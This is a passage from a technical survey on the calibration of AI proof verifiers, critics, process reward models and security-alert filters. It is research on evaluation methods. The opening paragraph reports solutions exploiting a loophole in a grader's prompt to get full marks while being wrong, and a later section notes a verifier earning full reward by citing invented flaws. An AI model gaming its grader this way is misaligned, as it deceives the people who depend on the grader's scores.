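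However, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test of this pipeline on 30 hard problems. On 28 of them, the pipeline's own grader gave its solution full marks five times out of five, yet most of these solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the grader's prompt, which the solutions had come to exploit. Naik and colleagues found that verifiers also miss errors by repeating the flawed reasoning or by filling the gap with their own argument. A meta-verifier might accept a mistaken objection in the same ways.

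Different models share errors too. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) to label every step of 200 proofs. Each got all the labels right on 72% to 80% of the proofs. If their errors were independent, we would expect all four to fail on fewer than one proof, but all four failed on 26.

Some of those 26 may be mislabeled. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review steps marked as errors in the unfiltered data, it judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest classes of mathematical error. The models' agreement could reflect either a shared blind spot or wrong labels.

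Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. With n judges and correlation ρ, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A checker from another developer is therefore probably better than a second copy of the verifier, though not fully independent.

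The GPT-OSS-120B checker in VerifierBench is much more reliable, agreeing with experts 96.7% of the time, but it is given the experts' notes, so that figure doesn't show how well a model can judge a flaw in a new proof. The notes do make the checker useful for providing training rewards. When Kong and colleagues rewarded a verifier for its reasons as well as its verdict, it rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% when they rewarded the verdict alone. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is a few proofs at most.

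A checker can also test the disputed mathematics directly. Dang and colleagues take a doubtful claim out of its proof and ask fresh copies of the model to prove both the claim and its negation. A proof of a flagged step's negation would be stronger evidence of a flaw than another opinion, though someone would still have to check that proof.

### A calibrator that sorts flags

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate audit of each flagged flaw. A model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, then checks them one at a time. In one competition proof, an early result showed that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but {1, −2} is a counterexample. The check caught the error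 because the module put the earlier result next to the argument that misused it.

Rewriting can also introduce new errors. The researchers therefore pass all the flags to a model they call the calibrator, which compares them with the original proof. In the competition tests, it marks each flag as genuine or a false alarm, adds any errors the first check missed, and gives a verdict on every original step. Users can set how strict it is, for example about omitted routine work. The calibrator outputs no probabilities, so "calibration" here means filtering flags and setting a standard for errors.

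The filter is important to the method. When Barkallah and colleagues kept every flag and used the calibrator only to match flags to the original steps, the method did worse than a single prompt asking a model to grade the steps.

Another test of the method used GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A flag counted as correct only if it gave the same reason as a referee. In a single run, the method found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, compared with 54% and 76% for a plain prompt.

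These figures imply only about 21 flags per run, so the margin of error on the 77% is around 18 points. Precision would also probably be lower on ordinary submissions, because 13 of the 16 proofs were flawed and the researchers left out proofs that the referees disagreed on.

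## Verifiers trained to output probabilities

Verifiers trained to output probabilities usually estimate the chance of something other than a flagged flaw being real, such as a whole answer being right.

### The chance of finishing correctly

A process reward model scores a solution step by step, typically so that a system can drop unpromising attempts early. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, interpret the score as a forecast about the solver, the model that is writing the solution. If the solver has written steps x₁ to xₜ on question q, the score should equal

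$$p = P(\text{solver reaches a correct final answer} \mid q, x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

The chance p that the solver finishes correctly can differ widely from the chance that the steps so far are free of errors. A solver may multiply wrongly, notice on the next line and still finish correctly, so p can be high after a flawed step. It can also be low after a flawless step if the solver is weak. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, solves 0.4% of problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, so its average p is only 0.4% before it has written anything, when its solution contains no errors. A tool therefore can't use 1 − p as its confidence that a step is flawed.

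Nobody can observe p directly, so Park and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They took 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had the solver write eight solutions to each, then eight continuations from every step of each solution. If six of the eight continuations reached the right answer, the estimate was 0.75. With only eight continuations, the estimate is typically off by about 0.18 when the true chance is 0.5.

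The process reward model they studied most, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was far too optimistic. They used its scores to decide how many times a solver should attempt each question, up to 64. To have a chance C of at least one success, the solver needs about

$$n = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. For C = 99%, this is 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 90 if p is 0.05. The model's scores led to an average of 1.04 attempts per question on MATH500, a test set from the same collection, and 1.25 on AIME. It must therefore have given nearly every question at least a 99% chance of success before the solver had written a word. That would be a sensible answer to whether the solution contains an error so far. Part of the overestimate may come from treating a judgement of the steps as a forecast of the outcome.

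### Quantile regression

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues replaced the model's single output with three, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of p. They then retrained a small part of the model on the sampled success rates. If r is the output for quantile β and p̃ is the sampled rate, the loss is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde{p}-r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ r-\tilde{p}).$$

For the 10% quantile, a forecast that is 0.2 too high has a loss of 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low has a loss of 0.02. Training therefore lowers this output until the success rate is above it about 90% of the time. The loss for the 50% quantile penalizes both errors equally, and the table's "after" columns use this output.

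| Solver | MATH500 solved | ECE before | ECE after | AIME solved | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 3% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 67% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14% | 0.51 | 0.07 |
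| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |

On MATH500, the original scores were least accurate for the weakest solvers. On the harder AIME problems, the errors were mostly larger and the pattern reversed, with the strongest solver having the largest error. Perhaps a very weak solver's attempts at a hard problem look bad enough to get a low score, while a better solver's failed attempts look convincing.

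A low ECE means little on AIME, as with the proofs in TCSAlgBench, because most attempts fail. The retrained model's low errors there are therefore weak evidence that it generalizes beyond the MATH questions it was trained on. For Llama 3.2 1B, always forecasting failure would give an ECE of about 0.004, the same as in the table. The retrained model's cautious 10% forecasts led to between 91% and 100% of the maximum number of attempts on AIME, so they must have been low for nearly every question.

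The less common scores remained unreliable. With every bin weighted equally, ECE fell only from 0.46 to 0.40 on AIME with Llama 3.1 8B, and it rose slightly on MATH500 for two of the six solvers.

The new scores did help on MATH500. With the original scores, Llama 3.2 1B made about one attempt per question and solved 23% of the questions. With the retrained model's scores, it solved 46% while using 64% of the maximum of 64 attempts per question. It solved 48% when it always made all 64 attempts.

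Park and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a table of corrections for different score ranges. These methods often helped with weak solvers, whose chances of success the model nearly always overestimated, but typically failed on AIME. Like Platt scaling, they use only the score, whereas the retrained model can also use the text of the question and the steps.

### A poor scorer or a different solver

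A process reward model can make a wrong forecast because it misjudges the solution, or because it learned from a different solver. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate these errors. If r is the score, p₁ is the chance that the solver used for the training labels would succeed, and p₂ is the chance for the solver in use, then

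$$r - p_2 = (r - p_1) + (p_1 - p_2).$$

Suppose the scorer outputs 0.8, but the solver used in training would finish correctly 70% of the time and the current solver 40% of the time. The score is 0.4 too high for the current solver. The scorer's own mistake accounts for 0.1 of this error, and the change of solver accounts for 0.3.

They tested this on mathematics problems with images. When the solver stayed the same, errors on familiar problems were spread around zero, and errors on a set of geometry problems left out of training were much larger. They then switched to a weak solver with 2 billion parameters and estimated its chances from 16 continuations per step. The scores were too high even on familiar problems, and the overestimates were larger on an unfamiliar set. That set combined new problems with a new solver, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

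Qiao and colleagues' remedy combines several scorers. For each step, it gives more weight to the scorers likely to be reliable, judging by held-out examples, and then shifts weight towards the lower forecasts. They report more accurate scores, but the second adjustment lowers the score whenever the scorers disagree, regardless of which solver is in use, so it could make forecasts too low for a strong solver.

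For a critic, only the scorer's own error matters, because whether a flaw is real doesn't depend on who continues the work. But the results on new problems suggest that this error also grows when the work is unfamiliar.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches no doubt

Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling its outputs and making the highly rewarded ones more likely. For reasoning models, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a critic is trained in this way to raise a flag with confidence c. Let z be 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if not, and let p be the chance that it is real. The expected reward is

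$$E[z] = p,$$

which doesn't contain c. The critic earns as much by writing 99% as by writing 1%, so it has no reason to report doubt.

With the Brier score as a loss, the confidence matters:

$$E[(c-z)^2] = p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

The first term depends only on how uncertain it is that the flaw is real. The second is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so the critic does best by reporting the true probability.

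A right-or-wrong reward encourages overconfidence when confidence comes from token probabilities, as *SanSi* (2026) explains for a model that chooses from fixed options. Suppose "real" is the correct verdict 60% of the time, and the model chooses it with probability q. The expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. *SanSi* avoids this by subtracting the probability of the chosen option from the reward, which makes the expected training updates follow the Brier score.

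### Scoring whole answers

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier that most resembles a critic among those trained with a proper scoring rule. The verifier reads a question and two candidate solutions, writes out its reasoning, and rates each solution from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). The researchers trained it from Qwen3-8B, first on mathematics and then on a mix of mathematics and coding. The mathematics data contained 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 questions.

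They convert each rating v to a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and reward its logarithm. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for each solution is

$$y\log\hat{p} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{p}), \qquad \hat{p} = 0.1 + 0.08v.$$

A rating of 10 receives a reward of −0.11 if the answer is right and −2.30 if it is wrong, while a rating of 5 receives −0.69 either way. Without the limits of 0.1 and 0.9 on p̂, the penalty for a confident mistake could be arbitrarily large. Like the Brier score, this reward is highest in expectation when p̂ equals the true chance that the answer is right, if that chance is between 0.1 and 0.9. Garg and colleagues preferred it because squared error often pushed ratings to the extremes in training.

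The limits also mean that p̂, rather than the rating, should be read as a probability. The best rating is 8.75 for an answer with an 80% chance of being right, and 10 for any answer with a chance of 90% or more. A user who read a 10 as certainty would therefore be overconfident even if training had worked perfectly.

After training, the verifier's ratings separated right from wrong answers to AIME problems much better than the original model's, and varied less. The main results don't compare the ratings with how often answers were right, so they show better discrimination but don't measure calibration. When the researchers added coding problems, the ratings bunched around 5. The model seemed to have too little space to reason through hard problems, so the researchers gave it more and removed the hardest problems from training.

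This verifier also falls short of a critic because its reward depends only on the ratings. Like DeepSeek's first verifier, it can earn the full reward while citing invented flaws. Its explanations seem to have some value. When the models used them to write a final answer, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 65% to 71%, but Qwen3-32B's on AIME 2024 fell from 77% to 76%.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier trained to judge whole attempts to fix software bugs. It reads the full record of an AI agent's work and outputs YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES, after rescaling the probabilities of YES and NO to sum to one. The verifier was trained on attempts labelled by running tests, with a loss that is also a logarithmic scoring rule. Its expected calibration error was 0.48 with 500 labelled attempts and about 0.07 with 100,000.

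The mix of labels affected calibration much more than ranking. The table shows results for attempts by two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which fixes 52% of the test bugs, and Qwen3-Coder-Max, which fixes 67%.

| Successes to failures in training | Flash, ECE | Flash, AUROC | Max, ECE | Max, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 1:1 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| 1:2 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
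| 1:4 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 1:8 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

A verifier trained mostly on failures learns a low base rate of success, so its scores are probably too low where success is common. The 2:1 mix almost exactly matches Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate. It also worked best for Flash, whose success rate is closer to a 1:1 mix, so the base rate isn't the whole explanation.

### Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

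Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer questions and state their confidence. Their reward subtracts the Brier loss from the usual reward:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2.$$

The expected reward is p² − (c − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is correct and c is the model's stated confidence. If the model reports c = p, this equals p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct has a higher expected reward. The model therefore can't increase its expected reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, even though that answer has no Brier loss.

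The logarithmic score can't replace the Brier score in this reward, because it has no upper limit on its penalty. With c = p, the expected reward becomes

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0 for one that is certainly wrong. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance. Garg and colleagues' verifier doesn't have this problem, because it can't choose which answers to score.

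Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model got 63% right. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, as we would expect if it stated nearly 100% confidence every time. With the calibration reward, it got 62% right, ECE fell to 0.03, and AUROC rose to 0.69. The skill score was only about 0.1, so the model's confidence was well calibrated but not very informative.

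On six other sets of questions, the calibration reward reduced ECE from 0.46 to 0.21. A separate model, trained only to predict whether the answers were right, did almost as well on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. But it did worse on the other sets, with an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.21 and 0.68 for the model trained with the calibration reward.

A cheaper method trains only the confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then look at the probability qᵢ it gives to each possible confidence i from 0 to N, where N is 100 for percentages. The loss is the average Brier loss over all these values:

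$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

This loss is provably lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value closest to the true chance of being right. Training needs only labels for right and wrong answers, not target confidences. With 2,000 labelled answers, it took four minutes on four graphics processors.

The method can also score another model's work, which is closer to what a critic does. A trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored GPT-4o's answers with an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Average AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.63.

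### When training rarely samples the right value

A reward can reinforce only the confidence values that a model tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten answers per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%. The models used a few high values even for wrong answers. Training Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward improved calibration but not AUROC, because the model only moved between a few common values.

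They prove that the update for each value is proportional to how often the model already uses it. If the model writes value i with probability πᵢ and earns an average reward uᵢ for it, and its overall average reward is J, the update to that value's score before conversion to a probability is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose a flag has a 50% chance of being real, and the critic writes 0.9 in 99% of samples and 0.5 in the other 1%. The correct value, 0.5, gets a higher reward on average, but the expected update towards it is about 25 times smaller than if the critic wrote the two values equally often. If training samples eight outputs at a time, 92% of batches don't contain 0.5. The ConfTuner loss includes every possible value without sampling, but its updates are also multiplied by πᵢ, the critic's probability of writing value i, so they would also be small for rare values.

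The remedy in that study was to teach the model a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own label (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong answers 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. They then trained the model on equal numbers of answers at each target value. It learned to output the target confidence for every answer, but learned to reproduce the reasoning only from right answers.

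Another option is to avoid text altogether. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, add two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and use the probability of the first relative to the second. If z_H and z_L are the model's raw scores for the tokens, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}.$$

This number varies smoothly as the model's weights change, so training can reduce the squared error directly instead of relying on sampling to produce good values. Using this number also removes the random variation that comes from sampling a written confidence. A model that writes 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability has an expected Brier score 0.04 higher than one that always reports 0.7. On mathematics, their method produced 372 different confidence values, compared with 15 for Damani and colleagues' reward.

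The table compares ECE on tasks like those in training with ECE on unfamiliar ones. Each row has its own baseline and tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Baseline | Familiar: baseline | Familiar: method | Unfamiliar: baseline | Unfamiliar: method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues' calibration reward | Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
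| ConfTuner, Llama 8B | No training | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Wider range of values, then calibration reward | Calibration reward alone | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Special tokens, tested on mathematics | Calibration reward | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Every method reduced error on unfamiliar tasks, but the error was always higher there than on familiar ones. In the third row, the model got 46% of answers right on unfamiliar tasks and had a Brier score of 0.23, so its skill score was at most about 0.06. Its confidence was therefore barely more useful than the base rate. In the last row, "unfamiliar" means that the model was trained on code and tested on mathematics. The familiar figures in that row come from a single training run.

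The special tokens needed direct training to work well. Fan and colleagues' full method had an ECE of 0.09 on mathematics and 0.05 on code. When they kept the tokens but trained them only through a reward, ECE on mathematics was 0.26. When they instead directly trained a confidence based on the probabilities of ordinary digits, it was 0.25. A small separate classifier, added to a model trained only to answer correctly, reached 0.11 on mathematics and 0.13 on code.

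Direct training may matter less when a model chooses from fixed options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that with known labels, a direct loss has the same optimum as a reward and avoids sampling noise. But in three runs of *SanSi*, the reward gave a slightly lower ECE than the direct loss each time (0.08 against 0.09 on average).

### Rewarding a critic for each flag

No published critic appears to have been trained with a proper scoring rule on its confidence in each flag. *Peer Pressure* (2026) comes close, because it trains a model to detect security flaws in code and bases the reward on the model's reported confidence. However, near the alert threshold, an extra penalty for false alarms makes the report that earns the most reward differ from the model's actual confidence. The researchers also deliberately do not calibrate the combined confidence of several such models against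 how often they are right.

Such training would also have to control how many flags the critic raises. If Damani and colleagues' reward applied to each flag and silence scored zero, a flag with a 10% chance of being real would still score 0.01 on average, so the critic should report every flaw it could imagine. With the Brier loss alone, any uncertain flag would score worse than silence, so the critic should report only flaws it was sure about. Subtracting a fixed penalty k for each flag would be a compromise. A flag with probability p of being real would then score better than silence when p² is greater than k, so a penalty of 0.25 would favour flags that are more likely real than not.

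*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends using such scores more cautiously, to train a confidence estimate while the model's behaviour stays fixed rather than as the only reward for that behaviour. For a critic, this would mean collecting its flags first and then training only its confidence in them.

Either way, researchers would need a label for each flag that records whether the flaw exists at the cited place and for the stated reason. They would also need to merge duplicates, or a critic could earn the same reward repeatedly by rewording one obvious flaw. Recording whether the critic's advice worked wouldn't be enough, because that label also depends on the solver, as it does for process reward models. In *A-ProS* (2026), critics attached confidence scores to debugging hints, and a hint counted as successful if the next attempt passed. The best critic's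 ECE was 0.37 when GPT-5 wrote the code, but under this test a correct hint counts as a failure if the programmer model botches the repair.

For code, a program can supply some of these labels. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) made 7,358 buggy programs by changing correct solutions in one place and keeping only the versions that failed a test. To report a bug, a model must give a counterexample, which is an input on which the buggy program behaves differently from the correct one. Running both programs on that input shows whether the counterexample is valid. Before training, 61% of one small model's counterexamples were valid. The reward is 0.3 for answering "correct" and a fixed amount r for a valid counterexample, so reporting a bug has the higher expected reward when the model's chance of giving a valid counterexample is above 0.3/r. This trains the model to decide when to report a bug, but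 not to state a probability. A Brier reward on the same task would also require the model to state its confidence, which could be scored using the same check.

This works because a correct version of each program exists for comparison. For papers and most proofs, experts would have to label the flags, and reinforcement learning would keep producing new flags to label. Training only the confidence on a fixed set of labelled flags would be more practical. ConfTuner needed 2,000 labelled answers, and Kim and colleagues have already collected ratings for 2,960 criticisms of scientific papers.

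## Security alerts: scores, repeated verdicts and demonstrations

Security scanners raise an alert wherever code looks exploitable, for example where a user's input determines which element of an array to overwrite. Most scanners analyse code without running it (static analysis) and often miss an earlier check that makes the operation safe. A person or a model then has to decide whether each vulnerability is real. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 alerts from the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Tencent's reviewers had spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alert and judged 328 (76%) to be false alarms. The model-based methods in the study took less than two minutes and cost at most $0.12 per alert.

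Reviewing a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but wrongly dismissing a real alert leaves a vulnerability in the code. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and a missed vulnerability creates 50 hours of work. Dismissing an alert unread then saves time on average only if the chance that it is real is below 0.5%, a far stricter cutoff than code review tools use for posting comments. Whether dismissed alerts meet this cutoff is also hard to check. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.5% of them are real, a team would have to review about 600 and find no real vulnerability. Developers have therefore looked for evidence besides scores, such as agreement between runs and demonstrations like an input that triggers the bug.

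### Scoring a detection rule with two questions

*RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon Web Services uses to write rules for spotting attacks in web traffic. One rule covers a known flaw that lets attackers read private files through an add-on for Jira, a project management tool. The rule flags requests to the add-on's address that contain "../../", which moves up two folders.

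Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges each rule by estimating two probabilities. One is the chance that the rule misses some of the attacks in the vulnerability's description. The other is the chance that it targets a feature that merely tends to accompany the vulnerability. A rule that flagged "../../" at every address would have this second fault, because it would also match requests that have nothing to do with the add-on. The overall confidence is

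$$c = (1-p_{\text{miss}})(1-p_{\text{wrong feature}}).$$

If the estimates are 0.2 and 0.1, the confidence is 0.72, which is the chance that the rule has neither fault, provided the two faults are independent. In production, the two factors have separate cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7, so a rule can pass with an overall confidence of only 0.35. If a rule fails, the model that writes the rules gets the judge's explanation and tries again.

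On 100 rules, the confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.17, but both figures are uncertain. If half of the rules were good, the 95% interval for the AUROC would run from about 0.65 to 0.85, and an uneven split would usually widen it. Chance also inflates ECE in small samples. With ten bins of ten rules each, even a perfectly calibrated judge would typically have an ECE of around 0.1.

The labels add to the uncertainty. A rule counted as correct if more than 70% of the internet addresses it matched had a record of malicious activity. This label doesn't account for attacks that the rule missed, so it doesn't test the first factor of the score. A rule could also count as correct by matching harmless requests from known attackers.

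Garg and colleagues compared the judge's explanations with those of human experts for nine rules. The explanations matched for six of them. For example, both the judge and the experts identified a rule that would flag far more requests than the attack required. For the other three, the judge was overconfident and missed limitations that the experts had found. With only nine cases, the true rate of such overconfidence could be anywhere from about 12% to 65%.

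When the model stated its confidence in a rule while writing it, the number was always between 0.7 and 0.9 and did little to distinguish good rules from bad ones. Asking for the chance that a rule had a problem gave a better AUROC and ECE than asking for the chance that it was right. A consistent forecaster would do equally well with either wording, since the two probabilities must add up to one. Generic questions about false positives and false negatives also did worse than the specific ones.

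In a trial on 50 vulnerabilities, adding the judge cut the number of bad rules by 67% without reducing the number of good ones. But the judge also supplied explanations for the next attempt, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scores.

RuleForge scores detection rules for vulnerabilities that are already known, not claims that a vulnerability exists. A critic could borrow the approach by estimating the probability of each specific error that would make its flag wrong, such as overlooking an earlier check. Those estimates would need their own calibration test.

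### Repeating the verdict

Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, asked models to classify alerts as real bugs or false alarms and tried two ways to catch mistakes. Both methods run the model several times on an alert. The consistency check then looks at whether the verdicts agree, while reasoning evaluation has the model read the reasoning from each run and choose a verdict.

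The tests covered three sets of programs and used models that are now old, including o4-mini. On every set, the models reached at least 98% recall and at least 94.8% specificity. Two sets needed only the consistency check, and the third, FormAI, needed both methods.

These figures include alerts on which the runs disagreed, so they don't measure the accuracy of the verdicts that survived the check. A real bug counts towards recall if the tool marks it as needing repair or manual attention. Suppose that, of 100 real bugs, the runs agree that 80 are real, agree in dismissing two and disagree about 18. If the 18 go to a person, recall is 98%, although the model correctly identified only 80. Specificity is stricter because it counts only false alarms that the tool dismissed, so at most 5.2% of false alarms were left undecided or wrongly kept.

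If 24% of alerts were real, as with Tencent's, these rates would mean that about 86% of the alerts kept for attention and fewer than 1% of those dismissed were real. If only 2% of alerts were real, about 28% of those kept would be real.

High scores on public test sets can also come from memorization. Klieber and colleagues found that o4-mini could often identify the original test case in Juliet, a well-known collection, even after they removed identifying details. They therefore rely mainly on FormAI, with their own unpublished labels. In a few cases, the model's explanation convinced them that their label was wrong.

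### Why several runs can accept the same false statement

As in the audits of scientific papers, repeated runs can share a mistake that comes from their input. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models respond to false statements from an analysis tool. They took vulnerable and patched versions of real C and C++ functions and added notes about which checks the code contained.

Some notes on vulnerable functions falsely stated that the missing check was there. One claimed that line 12 checked for a negative index, when line 12 contained only "return -1". Some notes on patched functions falsely stated that an existing check was missing. The table compares the results for false and true notes about the same operations for one model, deepseek-chat.

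| False note | Verdicts right, true notes | Verdicts right, false notes | Answers disputing the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The check exists" (vulnerable code) | 75% | 64% | 28% |
| "The check is missing" (patched code) | 67% | 79% | 80% |

After a false warning, the model looked for the check and usually found it. It more often left a false assurance unexamined. The pattern held on average across seven further models, and false assurances reduced their detection of vulnerable functions by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. Kimi K2.6, one of the seven new models, was an exception to the pattern because it called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

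Liu and Gao compared different notes rather than repeated runs. But a false assurance that misleads a model once is likely to mislead it again, so the model could dismiss the same real vulnerability in ten runs out of ten. Reasoning evaluation might not help either, because every explanation could start from the same false premise.

The model, deepseek-chat, often failed to check assurances it could have refuted. When it had to verify each claim in a separate call, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false warnings. In a test on new code, showing it the refuted claims before the audit raised its accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, a difference that could be due to chance.

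Instructions within the audit prompt were less reliable. In the first test, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose by 18 points when the prompt told it to treat assurances as claims to verify. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Separate verification rejected 45% of the true statements about missing checks, so a team that used it to dismiss alerts could miss many real vulnerabilities. It is better suited to testing a tool's claims that code is safe.

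### Dismissing an alert means ruling out every run

Confirming and dismissing an alert require different evidence. If E(x) means that input x triggers the reported error, then

$$\text{real: } \exists x\,E(x), \qquad \text{false alarm: } \forall x\,\neg E(x).$$

One triggering input proves that the error can occur, but dismissing the alert means showing that no input triggers it, which testing can rarely do. A single 64-bit number can have about 18 quintillion values, and trying a million per second would take more than 500,000 years.

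Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, give the example of an Android audio driver bug that human reviewers and an earlier model-based filter had both overlooked. The driver rejects any count above 16, then uses the count to limit a loop that writes to an array of 16 items. The count is a 64-bit number that can be negative, so −4,294,967,279 passes the check. When the driver stores it as a 32-bit number, it becomes 17, and the loop writes past the end of the array.

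The EVIDENT system has the model write a harness rather than judge whether the alert is real. The harness is a small program that sets up the objects the driver needs and calls the relevant code. A conventional analyser, Frama-C/Eva, then works out which values each variable could take, so one analysis covers every input the harness allows. EVIDENT dismisses the alert only if the analyser shows that the error can't occur in the harness. Otherwise, it leaves the alert for a person to review.

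The harness could hide a bug. If the model limited the audio driver's count to between 0 and 16 in the harness, the analyser would correctly find no error there, but the driver would still be vulnerable. EVIDENT therefore makes numeric inputs cover the full range of their type. It also checks that the setup code hasn't narrowed that range, that the analyser reaches the reported operation, and that the harness hasn't bypassed an earlier step on the path the scanner reported.

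Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with filters in which the model makes the final decision. The test used 200 alerts from Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. All the systems in the table used GPT-5.5.

| System | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 | Dismissed alerts that were real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 13% | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 8% | 76.0% |
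| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 10% | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 0% | 71.0% |

The model-only filters were 2 to 5.5 points more accurate but missed 27.5% to 45% of the real bugs. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts a missed bug the same as a false alarm left for review. Before filtering, 20% of the alerts were real, so an alert that Codex dismissed was still more than half as likely to be real as an average alert.

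Li and colleagues ran every system three times per alert and took the majority verdict, so these misses happened despite voting. Dismissing an alert only when all three runs agreed it was false might have prevented some of them.

Changes to EVIDENT show where the model's judgement caused errors. When GPT-5.5 chose the input ranges and nothing checked the harness, the system dismissed nine real bugs. Requiring full ranges reduced this to one, and adding harness checks reduced it to zero. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision after seeing the analyser's results, it dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it misunderstood how C handles integers.

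EVIDENT also missed no bugs with three other models, although the weaker ones left more alerts unresolved. But zero misses among 40 bugs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%, and 39 of the bugs came from the same scanner. The researchers had developed the harness checks on these same 200 alerts, using a different model. The checks look for known kinds of mistake and can't prove that a harness preserves every way to trigger the bug. A dismissal is therefore much stronger evidence than a model's opinion, but it doesn't fully prove that the driver lacks the flagged bug.

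### What a triggering run can settle

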